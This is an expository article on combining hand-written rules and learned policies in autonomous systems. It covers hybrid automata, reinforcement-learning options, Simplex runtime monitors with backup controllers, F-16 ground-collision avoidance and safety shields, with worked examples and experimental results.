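# Dividing control between human-written rules and learned policies in autonomous systems

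## Boundaries, transition rules and policies

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that observes its surroundings and acts toward a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots and software agents that edit code. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) distinguish autonomy from ordinary automation by how much the designers can foresee. Engineers arrange a factory around a welding robot and plan for the variations it will meet. A self-driving car meets combinations of circumstances that nobody listed beforehand, so its software has to work out what to do as it drives.

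People can write an autonomous system's control software by hand or train it on data. The textbook describes a range from hand-designed pipelines to single trained models that turn camera images directly into actions, and adds that engineers often find it useful to combine the two. Combining them means deciding which parts of the system to write and which to train. That choice affects who can check the system, what happens when something breaks, and when a person gets a call for help. Dividing control into boundaries, transition rules and policies makes the choice easier to follow.

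### A delivery robot in three parts

Take a small wheeled robot that carries groceries along the pavements of a town.

The robot's *boundary* is a limit that people set on where it may operate or what it may do, and that the robot cannot change. Here the boundary is a permitted area that the operator draws on a map. The robot's software can read the map but not edit it.

A *transition rule* is the condition under which a system switches from one mode, or way of operating, to another. The robot has a driving mode and a stopping mode. Its transition rule is a line of code that switches it from driving to stopping if the battery falls below 10 per cent or a camera stops sending images.

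A *policy* is the mapping from what the system observes to what it does next. In driving mode, the robot's policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs a steering angle many times a second. This is a learned policy because engineers trained the network on recorded trips instead of writing its steering decisions by hand. In stopping mode, the policy is a few hand-written instructions that brake gently and lock the wheels.

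Boundaries, transition rules and policies depend on one another. To keep a robot from crossing a boundary on a map, a transition rule has to fire as the robot nears it, and the policy in the next mode has to stop the robot in the distance that remains. If the rule fires too late, the robot crosses even a correctly drawn boundary.

In automated driving, the *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers designed a driving system. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, quotes this definition from the industry's vocabulary. The domain works as a boundary when the vehicle may drive itself only under those conditions. A stationary car can leave its domain if fog comes down. *Fallback* is what happens when the main controller is not allowed or not able to continue. It usually aims for a *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped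 state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue its trip.

Driving and fallback are separate abilities. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, an entry in a European taxonomy, illustrates this with "Level 3" systems, which do all the driving within their domain but require a human who is ready to take over. Such a system may not be able to perform the fallback in every situation that requires one, in which case it prompts the human to take over. Similarly, an excellent record for the grocery robot's steering network is not evidence that the robot can park itself safely with a failed camera.

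### The hybrid automaton

Control theorists reached a similar division decades ago when modeling systems that change smoothly most of the time but occasionally switch abruptly. The standard model is the hybrid automaton. In *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996), each mode has a *flow condition*, usually a differential equation describing change within the mode, and an *invariant*, which must hold while the system stays in that mode. Each switch between modes has a *jump condition*, which must hold for the switch to occur. Later papers, including *Salted Fisher Information for Hybrid Systems* (2026), call the states that trigger a switch the *guard*.

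Henzinger's example is a thermostat. Let *x* be the temperature, starting at 20 degrees with the heater off.

- With the heater off, the temperature falls according to d*x*/d*t* = −0.1*x*. The invariant is *x* ≥ 18.
- With the heater on, it follows d*x*/d*t* = 5 − 0.1*x*. The invariant is *x* ≤ 22.
- The guard for switching on is *x* < 19, and the guard for switching off is *x* > 21.

The heater *may* come on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees, and it *must* come on by 18. The model doesn't specify when it comes on between those two temperatures. A designer could let a trained program choose the moment, for instance to save electricity, and the 18-degree limit would still hold.

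*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) builds this difference into its definitions. It describes a mode's invariant as its valid operation domain. Inside the domain, the controller can choose to switch modes (a controlled transition). When the state leaves the domain, the system has to switch (a forced transition). Within mode *i*, the state changes according to d*x*/d*t* = *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *u*, *d*), where *u* is the control input and *d* is a disturbance such as wind. A policy supplies only *u*. Physics determines the rest of the dynamics within a mode, as well as some of the transitions. For example, a jumping robot changes mode when it lands, regardless of its code.

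Writing a system down this way sometimes makes it possible to prove things about it. Henzinger poses a problem about a railway gate. A train sends a signal when it is 1,000 metres away, travelling at up to 50 metres per second. The controller orders the gate down after a short delay, and the gate takes 10 seconds to close. It must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres. The fastest train covers the 990 metres in between in 19.8 seconds, so any delay up to 9.8 seconds is safe. This is easy to check because each condition is a short inequality. There is no comparable shortcut for a neural network with millions of weights. Hand-written rules don't guarantee an answer either, and much of Henzinger's paper sorts hybrid automata by which questions about them an algorithm can answer.

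### Options in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

The basic method works one small action at a time, which is awkward for a task like "go and recharge". Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the *option*, a course of action that may last many steps, in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option is a triple ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩. The initiation set *I* contains the states in which the option may start. The policy *π* gives the probability of each action in each state. The termination condition *β* gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

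Their example is a robot docking with its battery charger. The docking policy only needs to cover states in which the charger is in sight, so those states make up *I*. The option ends with certainty if the robot docks or loses sight of the charger. This policy is handcrafted, but a learned one would fit the framework equally well.

| Part | Delivery robot | Hybrid automaton | Options framework |
|---|---|---|---|
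| Boundary | Permitted area on a map | Invariant | Initiation set |
| Transition rule | Stop if battery or sensors fail | Guard | Termination condition |
| Policy | Trained steering network | Within-mode dynamics | Policy |

The match is close but not exact. An initiation set limits only where an option may begin, so on its own it would let a robot start inside the permitted area and wander out. Sutton and colleagues prevent this with an assumption they call natural for the simplest options, that an option can continue only in states where it could also have started. Leaving *I* then ends the option, much as leaving an invariant forces a switch. The termination condition is also only half of a transition rule, since it determines when an option stops, while a separate policy over options chooses the next one. Neither formalism represents who wrote a condition or who can change it, whereas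 the delivery robot's boundary is a boundary because the robot cannot move it.

### Which parts can be learned

People can write or learn the boundaries, transition rules and policies separately. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a written rule determines when to switch between an untrusted controller and a verified backup. *Online Approximate Dynamic Programming within Linear Model Validity Regions* (2026) combines human-written transition rules with a controller that is still learning. Three of its four modes allow learning. In the fourth, a recovery mode, learning pauses until the system returns to an inner region of its state space. The paper proves that a system starting inside a larger outer region never leaves it.

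*Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reverses this arrangement by using readable programs as the modes and reinforcement learning to train the function that switches among them. In *Sample-Based Hybrid Mode Control* (2025), the modes may be learned policies, and an optimisation procedure computes the schedule of switches.

Learned transition rules can be readable. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that learns an entire state machine, including the conditions for changing mode and their numerical thresholds. In one task, getting a car out of a tight parking space, the learned machine drives forward and to the left until the gap to the car in front is at most 0.31, then backs up to the right until the gap behind is at most 0.33, and repeats. When the car's sideways position shows that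 it can get out, the machine switches to a third mode that straightens the car in the lane.

The algorithm alternates between two procedures. The "teacher" computes a good fixed sequence of actions for each of several starting positions. The "student" fits a single state machine to all of those sequences by searching through candidate switching conditions and tuning the numbers in them. The teacher then recomputes its sequences, favouring ones that the student's machine could reproduce. People still specify the goal, what counts as unsafe, and the grammar of possible conditions in advance. In the parking task, this grammar allows inequalities on single measurements, joined if necessary by "and" or "or".

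The learned rules are short enough for a person to edit. Inala and colleagues set the forward mode's steering to its maximum and lowered both gap thresholds to 0.1, so that the car used more of the space. They saw no straightforward way to make such a change to a neural network.

Whether the search reliably finds good rules is another matter. In the original experiments the state machine got the car out of every test space, including spaces tighter than any in training, and a neural network did not. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, ran the parking task again with 30 state machines and 15 neural networks, each from a different random start:

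| | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter test spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Share that solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

Selection probably explains part of the difference from the original result, since Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and kept the run that did best in training. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because if 2 runs in 30 succeed completely, a batch of five will contain such a run only about 29 per cent of the time. The state machines' performance drops less when the spaces get tighter, but it starts from a much lower level. Size may also be a limit, since all of the original tasks needed four modes or fewer and the number of possible structures grows exponentially as modes are added. Lin and colleagues likewise judge that diverse and complex behaviours are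 hard to learn with this approach. Readable rules are useful when most searches fail, because they let a person see what each search found.

### Three roles for a person

The division so far covers what people do before the system starts, but they may also have a role while it runs. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), which covers robots and AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure, distinguishes three human roles and a fully automated mode in which people have no routine part.

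A *gatekeeper* approves each important action before it happens. The delivery robot stops at every kerb and waits for a person to allow the crossing. A *supervisor* lets the system act and steps in if something looks wrong, like an operator who watches a dozen robots on a screen and can press a stop button. A *policy-maker*, such as the person who draws the robot's map, sets the goals and limits and leaves individual actions to the system.

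*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reports three very similar arrangements, which Amoroso and Tamburrini called denied, supervised and boxed autonomy in the debate on autonomous weapons.

The roles differ in what happens if the person falls asleep. Under a gatekeeper, the robot waits at the kerb. Under a supervisor, it carries on and nobody corrects its mistakes. Under a policy-maker, nothing changes, because nobody was watching individual actions and safety depends on the limits. The EU's AI Act bears on this last case. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the oversight measures it requires for high-risk systems include, where relevant, built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override itself. Such constraints are close to the definition of a boundary.

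The right role for people depends largely on how fast the system has to act and how much harm an error can do. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave the millisecond balancing of a power grid to the machine, since people are too slow for it, but would require human approval for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake could cause major damage. They also warn that a steady stream of alerts can overload the people who receive it and delay their response. This is a problem for supervision in particular, because it depends on someone noticing when something goes wrong.

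One system can use several roles at once. The robot might have a policy-maker for its map, a supervisor for ordinary pavements and a gatekeeper for busy roads. Switching between these roles requires a transition rule like any other, but people don't have to write it, because some robots calculate when to ask for help.

### Four questions for any system

Two systems can share a boundary and differ in everything else, so a general label such as "autonomous" or "human-supervised" leaves out most of what matters. The answers to four questions provide the missing information.

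1. **Who wrote each part?** For the delivery robot, the operator drew the boundary, an engineer wrote the transition rule and training produced the steering policy.
2. **Who can inspect or stop it?** Anyone who can read code can check the 10 per cent battery rule. The steering network is much harder to read, and the people best placed to test it work for the company that trained it. A stop button may belong to the operator, to a passer-by or to no one.
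3. **What happens on failure?** The robot brakes and locks its wheels. That is a reasonable fallback on a wide pavement and a poor one in the middle of a road.
4. **Who decides when to ask for help?** An engineer may have written the condition in advance, a person watching may decide on the spot, or the robot may compute the moment from its own estimate of how uncertain it is.

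## A verified backup controller behind an untrusted one

Learned policies often outperform controllers that engineers can prove safe. The Simplex architecture lets a machine use such a policy without a proof that the policy is safe. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A backup controller can do much less, perhaps only stop the machine, but it is simple enough to verify as safe. A runtime monitor tracks the system as it runs and switches control between the two. People write the switching rule and the backup controller, and the high-performance controller can be a learned policy.

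### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

Simplex began as a way to change software in a running factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had found a better production process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running copies of the program on several computers and taking a majority vote wouldn't have helped. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old version outvotes the new one and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority, the system follows the new version even when a bug makes its output wrong.

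Simplex instead uses programs that may behave differently as long as each meets the safety requirements. Sha and his co-authors demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to put bugs into the pendulum's control software while it ran, and reported that the changes could improve control but not degrade it.

Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the approach with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They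 run the fast one first, through a verified module that lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. The module then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is correct even when the fast program fails.

Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because there may be no quick test of whether a command is correct. Sha instead tests whether the safe controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the machine can safely carry out the command, even if the command's quality is unknown. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions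 that the older control laws can stabilise.

This only works if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt or delay the simple part. The simple part must also keep working under every fault the designers assumed might occur. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime layer for robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models.

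### When the monitor has to switch

An accident can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour, when no controller can prevent the crash.

The monitor therefore needs to know the *recoverable set*, *R*. This is the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. For a robot driving straight at a wall, let *d* be its distance from the wall, *v* its speed and *b* the braking that the safe controller can guarantee. Stopping takes a distance of *v*²/2*b*, so

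*R* = {(*d*, *v*) : *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*}.

The monitor checks the state only once per control cycle, and between checks the untrusted controller can do anything the motors allow. If the monitor waited until the robot reached the edge of *R*, the robot could leave *R* before the next check. The untrusted controller may therefore continue only if every state it could reach before the next check is also in *R*.

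To see why this is enough, suppose the robot starts in *R*. If it passes the check, it will still be in *R* at the next check. If it fails, the safe controller takes over immediately, while the state is still in *R* and therefore recoverable. The same argument applies at every later check, however the untrusted controller works.

Suppose the robot approaches the wall at 2 m/s and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The untrusted controller can accelerate toward the wall at up to 1 m/s², and the safe controller can brake at 2 m/s².

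- In one more cycle, the robot can travel up to 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m.
- Its speed can reach 2 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 2.1²/(2 × 2) = 1.1025 m.

The total is 1.3075 m, so the monitor must switch once the robot is closer than about 1.31 m to the wall. A monitor that used only the current braking distance of 1 m would not switch at 1.01 m. By the next check, the robot could be 0.805 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s, and it would hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s even under full braking. Similar reasoning gives a safe following distance between cars.

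The extra 0.31 m can cause unnecessary interventions. If the untrusted controller was about to brake at 1.2 m, it would have stopped in time, but the monitor interrupts it anyway. Designers can reduce the margin by checking more often. With a cycle of 0.01 seconds, the threshold falls to about 1.03 m. They can also test the actual command instead of assuming the worst. If the command is to hold a steady speed, and the motors can be relied on to obey, 1.2 m is enough.

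The proof also depends on the accuracy of the measurements. If the distance sensor reads 0.4 m too far, a robot that is 0.92 m from the wall appears to be at 1.32 m, so the monitor lets it continue when it is already too late to stop. Adding the largest possible sensor error to the threshold would fix this, but the monitor would then intervene at 1.71 m, more often unnecessarily.

### Switching back

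Handing control back too early can also cause rapid switching between the controllers. Suppose the monitor takes control of the same robot 1.30 m from the wall. After one cycle of braking, the robot is 1.11 m away and moving at 1.8 m/s. The rule requires only 1.09 m at that speed, so the monitor returns control to the untrusted controller. If that controller accelerates, the safe controller has to brake again a tenth of a second later.

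The robot never leaves the recoverable set, but it lurches as control switches rapidly between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out motors and make a ride unpleasant. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the safe controller active until a separate release condition holds. Another is to use different thresholds for taking over and handing back, as the thermostat in Henzinger's example does. Some designs correct individual actions instead of handing over control completely.

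### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two machines with neural networks as the untrusted controllers. Both use a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs in one virtual machine, and the monitor and safe controller run in another. If the network crashes or an attacker gets into its virtual machine, the monitor and safe controller should continue to work.

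The first machine is a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. Its state *x* consists of two angles and their rates of change. The recoverable set has no exact formula, so the researchers fitted an ellipsoid inside it, given by *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. The quantity *x*ᵀ*Px* is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The safe controller takes over at 1 and hands back control below 0.1, and the gap between these thresholds prevents chatter. When an experimenter gave the pendulum a hard push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control.

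Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they never saw the omission cause a problem. In simulation, they varied the pendulum's physical parameters by 5 per cent and found no state on the ellipsoid's boundary from which the safe controller failed. This is reasonable evidence that the pendulum has some safety margin, but they didn't calculate how much it needs.

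The slowest measured exchange with the network took 3.98 milliseconds, nearly all of the pendulum's 4-millisecond control cycle. The monitor also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time, so a late command can trigger a switch, just as a dangerous state can.

The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to divide the space ahead into three zones. The safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

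In normal runs the network never commanded more than 1 m/s, so the two speed limits had no effect. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover completed the course without a safety stop.

Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones smaller because cautious limits there would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network's normal top speed was 1 m/s. The monitor's setting therefore depends partly on a limit built into the untrusted controller.

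### Making the recoverable set larger

A better way to reduce unnecessary interventions is to show that the machine can recover from more states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path.

Before the robot runs, the software divides its possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, it calculates whether a backup controller could bring the robot back without breaking the 1-metre limit. It repeats this for paths of different curvature, which takes about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates how sharply the path ahead bends and uses only the results for those curvatures, so it doesn't have to allow for sharp bends when the pavement is straight.

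The robot also has two backup controllers. One aims for 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other aims for 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The untrusted controller can continue as long as at least one backup could rescue the robot. During a recovery, the monitor can change to a faster backup but never to a slower one, so it cannot switch back and forth between them. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also uses several backups, each designed for a different sampling period, so that the system can stay within a resource limit.

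In simulation, Jäger and colleagues reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per setup. With only the faster backup, the monitor switched when the robot was on average 0.392 m off its path. With both backups, it switched at 0.439 m, a gain of about 12 per cent. The robot stayed within the 1-metre limit in every run, and looking ahead one 0.05-second step was enough.

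One step was far too few on the physical robot. The table totals the results for three backup setups (each controller alone and both together) on circular paths of three curvatures.

| Look-ahead | Takeovers | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

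The one-step rule is correct for a machine that behaves exactly like its mathematical model. The researchers' model left out wheel slip, motor delays and other effects, and they had to find a large enough margin by trial. The setup with both backups enabled gave the untrusted controller the most freedom, but it also had the least room for error, since all three breaches at 10 steps happened in that setup.

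The length of path the monitor uses to estimate curvature is another compromise. The monitor can miss a sharp bend and intervene too late if the stretch is long, but noise in the data causes false alarms if it is short. Jäger and colleagues used the longer stretch on the physical robot to avoid false alarms.

Finally, they had a neural network trained on recorded human driving drive the robot on an outdoor course. Over three runs, the monitor took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot strayed no more than 0.41 m. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the course, which the researchers attribute to breaks in the planned path. The look-ahead was 12 steps, which they had not tried in the circular tests.

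### Letting the two sides cooperate

The trusted and untrusted sides can also share information. Sha and coauthors designed a system of this kind for self-driving cars by extending Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a verified lidar program looks for obstacles that the learned software has missed. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance, and this sets a speed below which the car can always stop in time. But Perception Simplex can respond only by braking to a halt, and it has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

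*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds communication in both directions. If the safety layer rejects a planned action, it sends the learned layer the constraint that the action would break and requests another plan. The safety layer accepts the new plan only if that plan passes the same check, and otherwise brakes. This can't weaken the guarantee, because every action still has to pass the check.

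The safety layer, in turn, uses the learned layer's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane.

The researchers tested the lane information in a driving simulator. In ten runs per condition, they made the learned layer drive as though an obstacle weren't there. When the obstacle was in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in 10 per cent of runs and the new design in 70 per cent, with no collisions. When it was in the car's own lane, the learned layer alone crashed every time, while both safety designs stopped every time. They tested the replanning link separately, in a different simulator whose planner could accept constraints. The car got past an obstacle in its lane and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs.

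Using learned lane information is the more debatable change because it makes the trusted side depend on software that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. They point out that a car with faulty lane detection is already dangerous, and that Simplex designs have always assumed that some other parts, such as the brakes, work.

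Their formula gives the probability of unsafe behaviour when both detectors fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that the lane error alone leads to unsafe behaviour, *f*₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing corrects it, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The overall probability is *f*₁ in the old design and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) in the new one. The size of the increase depends on these values, though the researchers call it marginal. With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability rises from 10 per cent to about 50 per cent.

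Safety therefore depends largely on how often both detectors fail at once. In the simulated car, both outputs come from the same trained model, so a single confusing scene could plausibly affect both. The guarantee also assumes that all sensors work and that no obstacle is moving towards the car.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. The human pilot is the unverified controller, and Auto GCAS takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground.

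According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers ranked their requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and then it protects nobody. In a study during its development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The first two requirements therefore produced many restrictions. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, and can choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low-level flying.

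Auto GCAS has one escape manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system takes control until the aircraft will clear the terrain. Each prediction tests whether the aircraft is still inside the recoverable set, so the system does not need to calculate the whole set in advance. Pilots already know the manoeuvre from their training, which helped them to trust it.

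To decide how late a takeover should come, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds, measured back from the last moment at which pulling up would just scrape the ground. They don't count a takeover within that limit as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The acceptable number of unnecessary interventions differs between machines. Lift doors can reopen for no reason many times a day, because this does little harm and failing to reopen could mean closing on someone.

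Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had publicly counted roughly a dozen aircraft saved. The count is good evidence that the system prevents crashes, but it doesn't measure how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to act.

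A bad navigation signal could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so other monitors check its inputs, and it does not activate if a supporting system has failed. Staying inactive is sensible with a pilot on board, who is usually able to fly. Designers of a driverless machine have to find another safe response to a failed sensor.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

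The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. A learned controller can fly the aircraft within flight limits that engineers set in advance. If the controller exceeds a limit, a monitoring system disconnects it and returns the aircraft to its ordinary flight controls and a safety pilot.

Learned controllers first flew the aircraft in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In September 2023, one flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA announced the results in April 2024 and said the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights. The following month, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft while a learned controller flew it. DARPA has since started another programme to extend the work to combat beyond visual range.

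The programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023, too few to show that a learned controller is safe without its backup. Its engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time, so the flights did not all test the same program. Sha and his colleagues designed Simplex in 1995 to make it safe to frequently change software that nobody has fully verified.

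## A written specification that filters a learner's actions

A *shield* leaves the learned controller in charge and filters its actions one at a time, much as a permission check does for a software agent, whereas a Simplex monitor switches the machine to a backup controller. People write a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, and an algorithm uses these to compute, without learning, a table of the actions that are safe in each situation.

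Filtering is especially useful during reinforcement learning, because the learner will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed a shield that filters actions from the first training step, so safety doesn't depend on how quickly the learner improves.

### From a safety rule to a table of actions

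The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second only when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner controls the valve and tries to save energy. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody has written down how, so the learner has to discover it.

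Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later. The rule has four parts:

- G(level > 0) and G(level < 100) keep the tank from running dry or overflowing.
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps.
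- The last part is the same with "open" and "close" swapped.

An algorithm turns this rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves to an error state as soon as an event breaks the rule. The tank's rule needs six ordinary states, which record the valve's position and whether it is free to move yet. A second automaton models the tank itself. It has 100 states, one per litre, and its transitions show how far the level can rise or fall in a second.

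The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game. The agent chooses the valve position, and the environment acts as an opponent that chooses how much water flows. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state. The game has 602 states, made up of 6 × 100 ordinary states, the error state, and one state for behaviour outside the model.

The next step is to find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the opponent does. It serves the same purpose as the recoverable set in Simplex. The algorithm starts with every state except the error state, then repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead to the error state or a removed state, until there are none left to remove.

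Suppose the tank holds 3 litres, the valve has been open for a while, and the learner tries to close it. Closing the valve looks harmless because 3 litres is well within the limits. The table shows the worst case.

| Time | Lowest possible level | Can the agent reopen the valve? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closes | 3 litres | No, it has just moved |
| 1 second later | 2 litres | No, the three seconds aren't up |
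| 2 seconds later | 1 litre | No, the three seconds aren't up |
| 3 seconds later | 0 litres | Yes, but the tank is dry |

The algorithm works through this sequence backwards. It removes the state with 1 litre and a valve that must stay closed, and then the similar state with 2 litres. The state with 3 litres and a freely movable valve stays in the winning region, because the agent can leave the valve open. But "close" leads from there to a removed state, so the algorithm excludes that action. Closing the valve would do no harm if nobody drew water, but the shield blocks it anyway because its guarantee has to hold for every flow the model allows.

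For each state, the finished table lists the actions that keep the game in the winning region. For the tank, this means an open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. The valve also can't open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. The computation took less than a second.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

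A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice. The learner then faces an ordinary learning problem with the unsafe actions removed. It never tries those actions, so it learns nothing about them.

A *post-posed* shield waits for the learner to choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. It can therefore protect a finished policy that someone trained without a shield. During training, though, designers have to decide what the learner should conclude about the action it proposed but did not carry out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

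- The learner can receive a penalty for the unsafe action. This teaches it to avoid the action without anything dangerous happening, but there is no guarantee that the final policy will be free of unsafe actions.
- The learner can credit the unsafe action with the reward that the replacement earned. Unsafe proposals may then become part of an optimal policy, because the shield always turns them into something safe.

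With either answer, the shield has to stay on after training.

The learner can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. This leaves more of the decision to the learner and lets it update its estimates for several actions at once. If the shield always chooses replacements in the same way, the learner can treat it as part of the environment, so the usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges still apply.

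### The original experiments

The experiments from 2017 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest, since they all took place in small simulated worlds.

In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. A large penalty for unsafe actions didn't solve the problem, and the unshielded learner that was given it never reached the top score. In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best route.

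A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, and it learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation but made no difference to the learning curve. The 2018 version of the paper adds a maze like Pac-Man's, and Alshiekh and colleagues report that the shielded learner cleared it from the first episode onwards.

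The proof guarantees that there are no violations whenever the model is right, and the model was exact in the grid worlds, so the absence of violations there is not really an experimental finding. The experiments did find faster learning, plausibly because the learner wastes less time on attempts that end in a crash.

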